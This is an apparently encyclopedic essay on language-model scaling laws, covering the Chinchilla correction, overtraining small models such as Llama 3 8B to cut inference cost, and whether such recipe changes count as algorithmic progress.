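Suppose a developer adopted the Chinchilla rule at 10^23 operations and then increased compute tenfold without changing anything else. Measured against the 2020 rule, the gain would double from 3.9 to 7.8. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, makes the same point about the transformer, whose advantage over the older networks it replaced grows with scale. A developer who switched to the transformer once and then only scaled up would seem to make algorithmic progress every year. Forethought's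 *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) adds that this kind of improvement is worth more if it is discovered later, when training runs are larger.

The small gain at small scale may also explain why the error lasted until 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake hardly mattered until training runs became huge, and that finding it required many compute-intensive runs. The first explanation is plausible for research models, although GPT-3 was already large enough in 2020 for a better split to save a good deal of compute. The second is weaker, since Porian and colleagues later recovered the right exponent with little compute.

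### Not a change of scaling exponent

A gain that grows with compute could also come from a change in how fast loss falls with scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates the general idea on a graph of capability against compute, where an improvement with a constant gain shifts the line sideways and one whose gain grows with scale makes it steeper.

The transformer seems to have made loss fall faster with compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, a type of network that was standard for language before 2017. In their experiments, reducible loss fell as C^(−0.093) for transformers and as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs. If both trends hold, the transformer's compute gain grows as about C^0.28. At small enough budgets the gain would fall below 1, and the LSTM would be the better choice.

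The switch from the 2020 rule to the Chinchilla rule works differently because it leaves the network and the loss formula's α and β unchanged. The exponents that changed, 0.73 and 0.27, describe how a developer splits compute between model size and data, not how fast the network learns from it. M(C) also never falls below 1, because no split can beat the best one. It equals 1 at a single budget and rises on both sides.

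At extremely large budgets, the size penalty under the 2020 rule becomes negligible, leaving only the data penalty, so the loss follows a power law with a lower exponent. Gundlach and colleagues use this limit to simplify M(C) to 6.13 × 10^−12 × C^0.508 for budgets of roughly 10^23 and above. But 10^23 is too small for this simplification, which gives 3.0 there, while the full formula gives 7.3. The size penalty is still 13% of the reducible loss at that budget, and omitting it causes a large error because the remainder is raised to the power 6.5.

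The growth also depends on developers continuing to follow the rule, because the large gains come from a ratio of tokens to parameters that keeps falling as budgets rise. If a developer instead always trained on 1.44 tokens per parameter, as Google did for PaLM, the gain from switching to the best split would be 1.8 at 10^22 operations and 1.7 at PaLM's budget, which is 250 times larger. These figures use the corrected constants, in which α and β are nearly equal, so a fixed ratio wastes nearly the same proportion of compute at every scale.

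### Published estimates

Early estimates were informal. *Algorithmic improvement is probably faster than scaling now*, a forum post, estimated the gain at a factor of four or more by "eyeballing it". A later forum comment used the corrected scaling law and lowered the estimate to between 1.6 and 2 for models of the time, which agrees well with the values above for GPT-3, PaLM and Gopher as their developers trained them.

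*Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* takes GPT-3 as its baseline and estimates that the correction cut compute by a factor of about 3, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 4.5. The estimate relies on an analysis by MosaicML, which found that a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 610 billion tokens should slightly outperform GPT-3 with about a third of the compute. The printed constants also give a factor of 3.0 for GPT-3. But with the corrected constants, the smaller model would be slightly worse than GPT-3, with a reducible loss of 0.211 against 0.191. Matching GPT-3 would take about 41 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, which lowers the saving to a factor of 1.6, still within the post's range.

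Ho and colleagues estimate a 1.75-fold gain at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and a fourfold gain at the scale of PaLM. Their method differs from the derivation of M(C). They find the lowest loss that Kaplan and colleagues' loss formula predicts for a given compute budget, then calculate how much compute it would take to reach that loss under the Chinchilla formula.

The formulas in this comparison recommend different splits, but they also predict different losses for the same model because they were fitted to different experiments. That difference in predicted loss would show up as higher or lower efficiency even if developers kept training models the same way. M(C) avoids this problem by using one formula to evaluate both splits, though it then depends entirely on that formula being right.

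GPT-3 and PaLM had several times more text for their size than Kaplan's 2020 rule implied, although Ho and colleagues support their choice of baseline by describing both models as close to that rule. GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter and PaLM had 1.44. Depending on how it is read, the rule gives between 0.2 and 0.5 at GPT-3's budget and between 0.08 and 0.2 at PaLM's.

The higher estimates come from applying the rule literally. Gundlach and colleagues' main figure is 3.7, the value of M(C) at 1.3 × 10^22 operations. They use this budget to represent 2023 because it lies on a long-run trend for notable models, but GPT-3 had used about 24 times as much three years earlier. They also say that the gain stays below 10 for much of the compute range now in use. Forethought summarizes their result as roughly no difference at 10^20 operations and a gain of about 10 or more at the largest scales.

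So the estimates conflict less than they seem to. Those between 1.6x and 2x use the corrected fit to calculate what developers could have saved on models they actually trained. Those around 3x or 4x mostly reflect the faulty fit, a more extreme baseline or a comparison between two different formulas. A gain of 10x or more would require a developer to follow the 2020 rule exactly at a scale where nobody is known to have done so.

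### A calculation, not an experiment

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs for other parts of their study, but trained none to measure M(C). Their "Kaplan Transformer" is an older style of transformer whose results they adjusted with the formula. They say this is not causal evidence, because for many models it is unclear which rule, if any, the developers followed.

There is little direct evidence to check the formula against. In a small test at 10^21 operations, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 2.80 and 4.74 billion parameters, and the result favored their own rule. The corrected formula predicts a difference in loss of only 0.009 between these sizes, equivalent to about 11% of the compute. The result agrees with the formula about which size is better, but a saving of 11% is little help in determining whether the saving at 10^23 operations is twofold or sevenfold.

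The formula is also least reliable for very lopsided splits. The five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues set aside all had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of the larger models among them had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute, and the reason is unknown. As Gundlach and colleagues read it, the 2020 rule drops below 0.4 tokens per parameter before compute reaches 10^23 operations. If real models do worse there than the formula predicts, M(C) is too low. But the outliers were small runs of around 10^19 operations, with less than a billion tokens each, so the high losses may have come from the short training rather than the ratio.

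Extrapolating far beyond the data is a further problem. Epoch AI criticizes Gundlach and colleagues for extending their LSTM results across five orders of magnitude of compute. M(C) is based on larger experiments and needs an extrapolation of only about 200-fold to reach Gopher's budget, but current training runs are much further away. At 10^26 operations, the 2020 rule gives a model with 34 trillion parameters trained on only 480 billion tokens, and the gain from abandoning the rule is 39-fold with the corrected constants or 130-fold with the printed ones. Probably no developer would have built such a model, since the developers of GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM had all used more text than the rule called for before anyone published a correction.

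## Training past the compute-optimal point to make inference cheaper

The Chinchilla rule minimizes the compute needed to train a model to a given loss, but it leaves out the cost of running the finished model (inference). A developer pays for training once and for inference on every token the model processes or generates, and a smaller model costs less per token. From 2023 on, developers therefore trained small models on far more text than the rule's amount, a practice researchers call overtraining.

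### The lifetime-cost objective

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, put both costs into one formula. A token takes about 2N operations at inference, a third of its cost in training. If users send and receive D_inf tokens over the model's lifetime, the total cost is

6ND + 2N × D_inf

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed a compute budget and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues instead fix the loss and look for the N and D that reach it at the lowest total cost. They assume that models of equal quality are used equally, whatever their size.

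The inference term makes parameters more expensive but adds nothing to the price of a training token, so the best model becomes smaller and needs more text. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best split:

α × size penalty = β × data penalty × (1 + D_inf/(3D))

Without the bracket, this is the Chinchilla condition. If users send far fewer tokens than the developer trained on, the bracket is close to 1 and the Chinchilla condition is still nearly right. The equations have no closed-form solution for N and D, so Sardana and colleagues solved them numerically with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants. To match a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model that will serve 100 billion tokens, the best choice is to train 6 billion parameters on 1.18 times as much text. To match a 30-billion-parameter model that will serve 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is 13.6 billion parameters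 and 2.84 times as much text, which lowers total compute by 28%.

Counting operations understates the cost of inference. Chips typically reach 40–60% of their peak speed in training. But a model writes text one token at a time, which leaves the chips idle much of the time while data arrives from memory, and utilization can fall to about 1%. Sardana and colleagues repeated their analysis in dollars, assuming 50% utilization for training and reading prompts and 1% for writing. For a model that matches the quality of a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model and serves 2 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla split needs only 1.3% more operations than the most compute-efficient alternative, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one. The 1% figure is at the low end, and servers that process many requests together reach higher utilization.

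Parameter count is also an imperfect guide to running costs. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (Bian, Yan and Venkataraman, 2025) found that, depending on their architecture, models of the same size can differ by a factor of up to 3.5 in latency, the time a user waits.

### From LLaMA to the open models of 2026

Meta made the case for overtraining when it released its first LLaMA models in February 2023. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *LLaMA* that Hoffmann and colleagues' objective ignores inference. They noted that the Chinchilla rule would give a 10-billion-parameter model about 200 billion tokens, but their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion. Their 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single GPU. The largest LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, stayed close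 to the Chinchilla ratio.

Meta then trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion. Other developers of open-weight models went further. Token counts for many of their models appear in Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* and in *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, which runs to February 2026. The counts for the newest entries below come from Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M* and, for DeepSeek-V4, from The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

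| Model | Year | Parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 2023 | 6.7 billion | all | 1 trillion | 149 | 149 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | all | 2 trillion | 286 | 286 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | all | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 27 billion | all | 14 trillion | 519 | 519 |
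| Qwen3 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | all | 36 trillion | 1,125 | 1,125 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 484 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | all | 6 trillion | 188 | 188 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2025 | 30 billion | 3.5 billion | 25 trillion | 833 | 7,143 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 713 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,462 |
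| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 673 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 2026 | 0.35 billion | all | 28 trillion | 80,000 | 80,000 |

Several of these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Their training and inference compute therefore depends mainly on these active parameters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that training tokens per active parameter have grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models are at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

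Part of that growth comes from the switch to mixture-of-experts models, which lowers the number of active parameters even if developers train on no more text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has almost exactly the Chinchilla ratio when all its parameters are counted, but 34 times that ratio when only the active ones are. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the rule from dense models, so neither figure is an exact measure of how overtrained the model is.

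Developers also tend to use about the same amount of text for every model size in a family. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens as well, or 214 per parameter, and Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion, or 39 per parameter. The largest model's ratio was less than twice the Chinchilla ratio, while the smallest model's was almost a hundred times as high. Developers may therefore have reached some of the extreme ratios more because they already had the text than because of a calculation about inference.

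### Llama 3 8B as an example

Training Llama 3 8B took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 operations. The loss formula gives the compute-optimal model that would match it. With the constants printed in 2022, Llama 3 8B has a size penalty of 0.1745 and a data penalty of 0.0840, for a reducible loss of 0.2585. Under the Chinchilla condition, the same total splits into a size penalty of 0.1168 and a data penalty of 0.1418. Solving each for its scale gives

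N = (406.4/0.1168)^(1/0.34) ≈ 26 billion parameters

D = (410.7/0.1418)^(1/0.28) ≈ 2.3 trillion tokens

Training this model takes 3.6 × 10^23 operations, half as many as Llama 3 8B. But Llama 3 8B has 18 billion fewer parameters, which saves about 3.6 × 10^10 operations on every token served. These savings offset its extra 3.6 × 10^23 training operations after 9.9 trillion served tokens.

Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants make overtraining look much more expensive:

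| Quantity | Printed constants | Same constants before rounding | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal model with equal loss | 26.1 billion parameters | 29.5 billion | 33.8 billion |
| Its training tokens | 2.31 trillion | 1.64 trillion | 0.64 trillion |
| Its training compute | 3.6 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 8B's compute relative to it | 2.0 times | 2.5 times | 5.5 times |
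| Served tokens needed to repay the difference | 9.9 trillion | 10.0 trillion | 11.4 trillion |

In the corrected fit, the data penalty falls faster as training text increases. By 15 trillion tokens it is only 0.032, against a size penalty of 0.173, so the last few trillion tokens barely improved a model this small. The break-even point hardly moves because the model that matches Llama 3 8B is also larger under the corrected constants, and would take more compute to run.

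A service that handles a billion tokens a day would take 31 years to reach 11.4 trillion, and one that handles 100 billion a day would take less than four months. In dollars, the extra training pays off much sooner. Sardana and colleagues assume an average request of 70 tokens read and 215 written. At their utilization rates, an operation then costs about 38 times as much at inference as in training, which lowers the break-even point to about 0.3 trillion tokens. That point would be somewhat higher if inference ran on cheaper hardware or with less precise arithmetic, as it often does.

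Breaking even does not make Llama 3 8B the best choice, because a model between 8 and 34 billion parameters might be cheaper than either. Here are the sizes that minimize lifetime operations at Llama 3 8B's predicted loss, using the corrected constants:

| Served tokens | Best size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Saving over the Chinchilla split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.8 billion | 0.64 trillion | 19 | none |
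| 1 trillion | 23 billion | 1.0 trillion | 43 | 7% |
| 10 trillion | 13.4 billion | 2.6 trillion | 190 | 41% |
| 100 trillion | 8.7 billion | 9.9 trillion | 1,100 | 67% |
| 190 trillion | 8.0 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 71% |

If we count operations, Meta's choice is optimal only if people run about 190 trillion tokens through the model. At Sardana and colleagues' costs, the figure is about 5 trillion. But Meta gave the model away, so it paid for the training while others got much of the saving on inference. Meta may also have wanted a model that fits on ordinary hardware, which the objective doesn't take into account.

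*Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* objects that the objective is impractical because a developer has to estimate lifetime use before training. That is a real difficulty, but even a rough forecast helps. A developer who plans for 10 trillion tokens and serves 100 trillion uses 28% more operations than necessary, and one who plans for 100 trillion and serves 10 trillion uses 46% more. Both errors are smaller than the 69% excess from using the Chinchilla split when serving 10 trillion tokens.

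Training compute also rises faster as the model shrinks. Starting from 33.8 billion parameters, halving the size raises training compute by 26%, but quartering it raises compute 4.5-fold. Below 4.9 billion parameters, the size penalty alone exceeds Llama 3 8B's entire reducible loss, so no amount of training text would let the smaller model match Llama 3 8B's loss. In the corrected formula, this minimum size is always about 15% of the compute-optimal size, so overtraining can cut the compute needed to run a model of given quality by at most a factor of about seven.

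### How far the predictions hold

All these figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the data it was fitted to, because Hoffmann and colleagues trained almost exclusively at ratios below about 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues tested higher ratios with 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They trained the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others on no more than 1,000. Loss and errors on a broad set of benchmarks kept falling, even at the highest ratios tested.

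That is some evidence against Harm de Vries's earlier suggestion that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size can never match the compute-optimal model's loss. It doesn't rule out a smaller minimum size, though, because a loss also keeps falling as it gradually approaches a limit.

When Sardana and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much extra text would help at higher ratios. Even when fitted to all their data, it described the smallest model's long runs poorly. If the corrected constants have the same bias, Llama 3 8B matches a smaller compute-optimal model than the table shows. Its training penalty is then above 5.5, and the compute saved at inference takes longer to offset it.

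Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, had more success with prediction. They trained 104 models on three datasets, at ratios from 5 to 640. When they held the ratio fixed, reducible loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate whatever the ratio was, as the loss formula implies. If α and β are equal, the formula takes this form, with M for tokens per parameter:

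L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

Here a, b and η are fitted constants. The bracketed term determines how the ratio affects the loss, and η, which equals α/2, determines how fast the loss falls as compute increases.

Gadre and colleagues fitted this formula to five small runs and used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute. The prediction was within 0.7% of the actual loss. This is less precise than it sounds because most of the loss is irreducible. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a 0.7% difference in loss at that scale corresponds to roughly a quarter of the compute.

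The two studies probably differ because one of the five runs Gadre and colleagues used to fit their formula already had 320 tokens per parameter, while Sardana and colleagues' low-ratio fit included no heavily overtrained runs. A developer can apparently predict an overtrained model's loss fairly well, but only after training some other overtrained models. Benchmark results are harder to predict. Gadre and colleagues predicted their overtrained model's average error on 17 tasks to within 3.6%, but for a larger model trained at the usual ratio, some predictions for single tasks were off by about 80%.

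### Fine-tuning and low precision

After this main training phase, called pretraining, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller dataset, for example so that it follows instructions, so a low pretraining loss is not their final goal. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that too much pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse. They compared copies of OLMo-1B, an openly documented model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining were better. After fine-tuning on a dataset of human preferences, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on science questions. Its performance was roughly level with that of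 a copy trained on only 1.5 trillion.

These copies came from a single run and had stopped at different learning rates, which could have affected the comparison. So Springer and colleagues also trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, each with its own complete learning-rate decay. They added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its loss. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. More pretraining helps until the harm from this growing fragility exceeds the benefit. Gentler fine-tuning delays that point but also limits how much the model can learn from the new data.

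The evidence is weaker for widely used models. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500. Llama 3 8B lies between the two, so if the decline depends on this ratio, these results don't show whether the model was trained for too long.

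Low precision is another way to make inference cheaper, and it conflicts with overtraining. Developers often quantize a finished model, rounding its parameters from 16 bits to 8 or 4 so that they take less memory. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured the damage in models of 30 to 220 million parameters, at ratios of up to about 1,000. With P for the number of bits after rounding, the added loss was close to

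δ = c × (D^γ₁/N^γ₂) × e^(−P/γ₃)

where c and the γs are fitted constants. The exponents on D and N were similar, so the damage depends roughly on tokens per parameter, and it grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text packs more information into each parameter and so loses more when a developer rounds it.

At any given precision, therefore, pretraining on more than a certain amount of text makes the quantized model worse. In their experiments this happened only at the highest ratios and lowest precisions. A developer who plans to serve a model in 4 bits should therefore stop training earlier, or train a larger model, than the lifetime-cost objective suggests. Another option is to train in low precision so that the model adapts to it, but according to *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026), part of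 the error from rounding the parameters may not disappear with more training.

### Repeated sampling and reinforcement learning

Sardana and colleagues treat inference as a cost set by demand. Since 2024, developers have also used inference to improve answers, by letting a model reason at length or try a problem many times. A smaller model can then make more attempts for the same money.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, chose model size, training tokens and the number of attempts together. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. They fixed separate budgets for training and inference. An inference budget of C_inf per output token pays for k = C_inf/(2N) attempts, so a model half the size gets twice as many. They then added a term for k to the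 loss formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

G and γ are also fitted constants. Because k falls as N rises, a larger model now reduces one penalty but increases another, so the best model size is smaller.

Roberts and colleagues fitted this to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters, 85 of which came from Porian and colleagues' experiments. The best models were far smaller and more overtrained than the Chinchilla rule recommends, and a second method that modeled accuracy directly put the optimum even further in that direction. In one comparison, every model had the same training compute and inference budget. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, a 37-million-parameter model trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter could make 27 attempts and succeeded 50% of the time. The best model that roughly followed the Chinchilla rule had 455 million parameters, could make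 only two attempts and succeeded 27% of the time.

The overtrained models scored higher on all eight tasks, but these models are tiny, and on some tasks both kinds of model were almost always wrong. On one set of science questions, the higher score was 0.14%. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only when there is a way to identify the correct attempt, such as a test suite for a computer program. Fine-tuning reduced the advantage of overtraining somewhat, consistent with Springer and colleagues' result, but did not remove it.

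The estimate of 2N per token leaves out attention, the work of relating each new token to the earlier ones, which adds up in long chains of reasoning. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) includes it. Attention increases the compute needed for inference, but the increase depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model, so it gives less reason to cut parameters.

Reinforcement learning makes inference part of training. The model generates many attempts at a task, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Each token takes about 2N operations to generate and up to 6N more to learn from. A developer who plans a long phase of reinforcement learning therefore has a reason to choose a smaller model, even without counting the inference done for users. Roberts and colleagues used only ordinary fine-tuning, so their experiments do not show how far reinforcement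 learning would move the optimum.

The pressure to cut inference costs is likely to continue. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them.

### A trade between two costs

By the corrected constants, Llama 3 8B took 5.5 times as much compute to train as the compute-optimal model of equal quality, but it takes 4.2 times less compute to serve each token. Measures of progress that count only training compute will therefore record the overtraining as a loss, with a compute-equivalent gain of about 0.18.

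The 2022 correction reduced inference compute without requiring more training compute. Chinchilla took about as much compute to train as Gopher and a quarter as much to run. Anyone following the old rule could gain by switching, whatever they planned to do with the model. The right amount of overtraining, however, depends on how much people will use the model. For a research model that nobody will run again, the Chinchilla split still requires the least compute.

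Overtraining also did not depend on discovering a better way to train. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 already implied that a smaller model trained on more text could match a larger one, and how much extra training compute this would take. Later experiments showed that this trade-off continues at ratios of text to model size they had not tested, but worsens faster than the formula predicts. The main change was that developers began to minimize the combined cost of training and running a model, and accepted a higher training cost to do so.

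## Whether correcting a recipe is an algorithmic advance

The Chinchilla rule and overtraining changed two numbers that every developer already had to choose, parameters and training tokens, and left the transformer itself unchanged. Whether that is an algorithmic advance depends on whether the phrase means a better result for the same compute, a result that was previously out of reach, or new knowledge about how to train. A change that fits one of these meanings usually fits the others, but a recipe correction may fit only some of them. To show this, the section compares the Chinchilla rule with overtraining, a better learning-rate schedule, the removal of duplicated training text, and the transformer's replacement of recurrent networks such as the LSTM.

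### The outcome definition

Under the outcome definition, an algorithmic advance is anything that lowers the compute needed for a given performance. Gundlach and colleagues use "algorithm" in this broad sense, writing that a training algorithm includes everything except compute. Epoch AI defines software progress similarly and gives filtering training data as an example. It adds that the usual name, "algorithmic progress", is probably a misnomer, since better data may account for most of the gains.

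Economists define technical change just as broadly. In 1957 Robert Solow used the term to mean "any kind of shift in the production function," according to *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*. A production function gives the output for each combination of inputs, so whether the Chinchilla correction counts depends on what we treat as an input. If compute is the only input, the correction shifted the function, because the same compute now achieves a lower loss. If parameters and tokens are separate inputs, the function is the loss formula, which did not change in 2022, and developers only moved to a different point on it.

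The outcome definition is practical because it doesn't require dividing a gain among its causes, which is often impossible. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer and reversed four newer choices, including its activation function and its learning-rate schedule. The gains they estimated for the separate changes multiply to 3.55-fold, but all four together gave only 1.33-fold. The value of one part depends on the parts and settings around it. They compare this to a Model T engine, which might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T.

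Distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is the hardest case for this definition. In an example from Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. This apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not exist. The outcome definition therefore needs a further rule about which models' compute to count. Epoch AI also points out that distillation doesn't help a developer get better results at the scale of its largest run so far.

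Counting the correction as an algorithmic advance also gives the most credit to developers whose earlier split of compute between model size and training data was furthest from optimal. A developer who happened to choose the best split in 2020 would have gained nothing from the correction in 2022, and so would be counted as having made no progress.

### The frontier definition

Economists who study productivity distinguish between catching up with the best available methods and improving those methods. The distinction builds on a 1957 paper by Michael Farrell, which *Farrell Revisited* (Førsund, Kittelsen and Krivonozhko, 2007) explains in detail. Farrell defined a producer's overall efficiency as its technical efficiency multiplied by its price efficiency. Technical efficiency is the fraction of its inputs the producer would need under best practice, keeping the inputs in the same proportions.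 Price efficiency, now usually called allocative efficiency, is the lowest possible cost of the output divided by its cost under best practice at those proportions.

Training runs fit this scheme fairly well, with parameters and tokens as the inputs and compute in place of cost. Under the corrected loss formula, a model with 47 billion parameters and 890 billion tokens would match Gopher's predicted loss with half of Gopher's compute, so Gopher's allocative efficiency was about 0.5. If bad tuning had also made the run use 25% more compute than it needed at Gopher's ratio of parameters to tokens, its technical efficiency would have been 0.8 and its overall efficiency 0.4.

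Later economists applied the idea to changes over time. Nishimizu and Page's *Total Factor Productivity Growth, Technological Progress and Technical Efficiency Change* (1982) separated technical progress from changes in efficiency in Yugoslavia between 1965 and 1978. Kumar and Russell's *Technological Change, Technological Catch-up, and Capital Deepening* (2002) made a similar separation for 57 countries between 1965 and 1990, with capital accumulation as a third source of growth. It classes any reduction in misallocation as catch-up.

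Under the frontier definition, an advance is something that existing components could not achieve. The Chinchilla rule does not qualify, because anyone who could train Gopher could have trained a smaller model on more text with the same kind of network and the same hardware.

The case for this definition is that catching up can't gain more than the size of the gap. In Kumar and Russell's data, Hong Kong produced 45% of what the frontier allowed for its inputs in 1965 and all of it in 1990. It can't repeat that gain unless the frontier moves. Kumar and Russell also found more catch-up in countries that started further from the frontier, just as Megatron-Turing NLG had more to gain than GPT-3.

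Overtraining is an allocative choice, not catch-up or technical change. *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement* (Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell, 2004) describes allocative efficiency as avoiding misallocation given relative prices, and a developer who expects heavy use faces a higher price for each parameter. With the model and the frontier unchanged, Llama 3 8B's overall efficiency is 0.18 if nobody uses the model, about 0.54 if it serves 10 trillion tokens and about 0.97 if it serves 100 trillion.

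Whether Chinchilla moved the frontier, however, depends on how the frontier is drawn. Kumar and Russell drew theirs from the best performance in their sample, and they warn that the true frontier could be higher. Sierra Leone, one of the poorest countries they studied, was on their frontier in both years, perhaps because the method missed what was possible with so little capital. A frontier drawn in 2021 from the largest language models would have had the same weakness. GPT-3 had the highest ratio of tokens to parameters among them, at 1.7, so the sample contained no evidence that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 was better, and by this measure Chinchilla moved the frontier.

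Charnes and colleagues (1978), in *Measuring the efficiency of the decision making units*, call this kind of comparison relative efficiency and consider it less satisfactory than a comparison with a frontier known from engineering, which economists rarely have. For language models, the loss formula provides such a frontier, and by that standard the correction was catch-up. But this standard depends on hindsight, because the best engineering estimate of the frontier in 2020 was Kaplan and colleagues' own formula, by which GPT-3 had used too much text.

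"Existing component" is also hard to define. A learning-rate schedule is a list of numbers, and a developer could have typed in any list before anyone recommended it. But the transformer was also a new arrangement of operations that other networks already used, including attention. Under a strict enough reading of the frontier definition, nothing counts as an advance, because every new method is a program that someone could have written earlier.

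Even when a new component is clearly different from the old one, the size of the frontier shift depends on how well researchers tuned the old one. Researchers usually train transformers with an optimizer called Adam, and they long believed that a simpler one, SGD, was inherently worse. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.67-fold advantage for Adam's variant AdamW over SGD, using SGD settings from a study that had found only a very small gap. They accept that undiscovered settings might also narrow the gap between transformers and LSTMs, since few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs. Some of the apparent shift from a new component may therefore reflect incomplete tuning of the old one.

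### The knowledge definition

The better split was available in 2021, but no developer had much reason to choose it. The best published evidence favored still larger models, and runs of that size cost too much for anyone to try a range of splits. The knowledge definition starts from this point and treats finding an unknown optimum as a discovery.

Some growth economists think of technology as instructions for combining inputs. "Train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens" is a better instruction than "train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens", though the inputs are the same. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, model this kind of progress. In their model, a person does not know how best to operate a technology, but learns through use and becomes more productive. They treat the resulting expertise as a form of capital.

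*A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves* (1995) separates the invention of new techniques from the improvement of existing ones. According to the paper, economists roughly attribute invention to research and improvement to experience. The Chinchilla correction was an improvement, but it came from research rather than experience. OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia all gained experience with very large models without finding the error. Hoffmann and colleagues found it through hundreds of experimental runs, so the correction's origin looks more like that of an invention.

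The knowledge definition counts a discovery as an advance even if it saves no compute, but it gives no way to measure the size of such an advance. In 2024, Pearce and Song, and Porian and colleagues, worked out why the two rules differed, which added to what researchers knew about training. But a developer who already followed the Chinchilla rule could not use their findings to train a large model with less compute.

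Anyone adding up discoveries also has to decide whether to subtract anything for mistakes. The 2020 rule was accepted as knowledge for two years, although it encouraged developers to waste compute on their largest models.

### The five cases compared

| Change | Outcome: less compute for the same performance? | Frontier: unattainable with existing components? | Knowledge: did someone have to discover it? |
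|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule | Yes | No, it was catch-up | Yes |
| Overtraining | Only if inference counts and use is heavy | No, it was a response to different costs | Mostly no, since the 2022 formula already implied it |
| Better learning-rate schedule | Yes, though often by little | No, if the optimizer stays the same | Yes, the first time |
| Removing duplicated text | Yes, if performance on new text improves | No, if developers already had the text and the tools | Yes, the first time |
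| Transformer replacing recurrent networks | Yes, at large enough scale | Yes | Yes |

The transformer is the only change that counts under every definition, and its gain was also much larger. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, put it at 20- to 50-fold, using results from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. For English-to-French translation, the best earlier model took 7.7 × 10^19 operations to train, while a small transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18, a 23-fold saving. The upper figure comes from comparing a larger transformer with a group of non-recurrent networks that had used about 52 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain over the LSTM of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. No adjustment to the split between parameters and tokens is known to have produced a gain that large.

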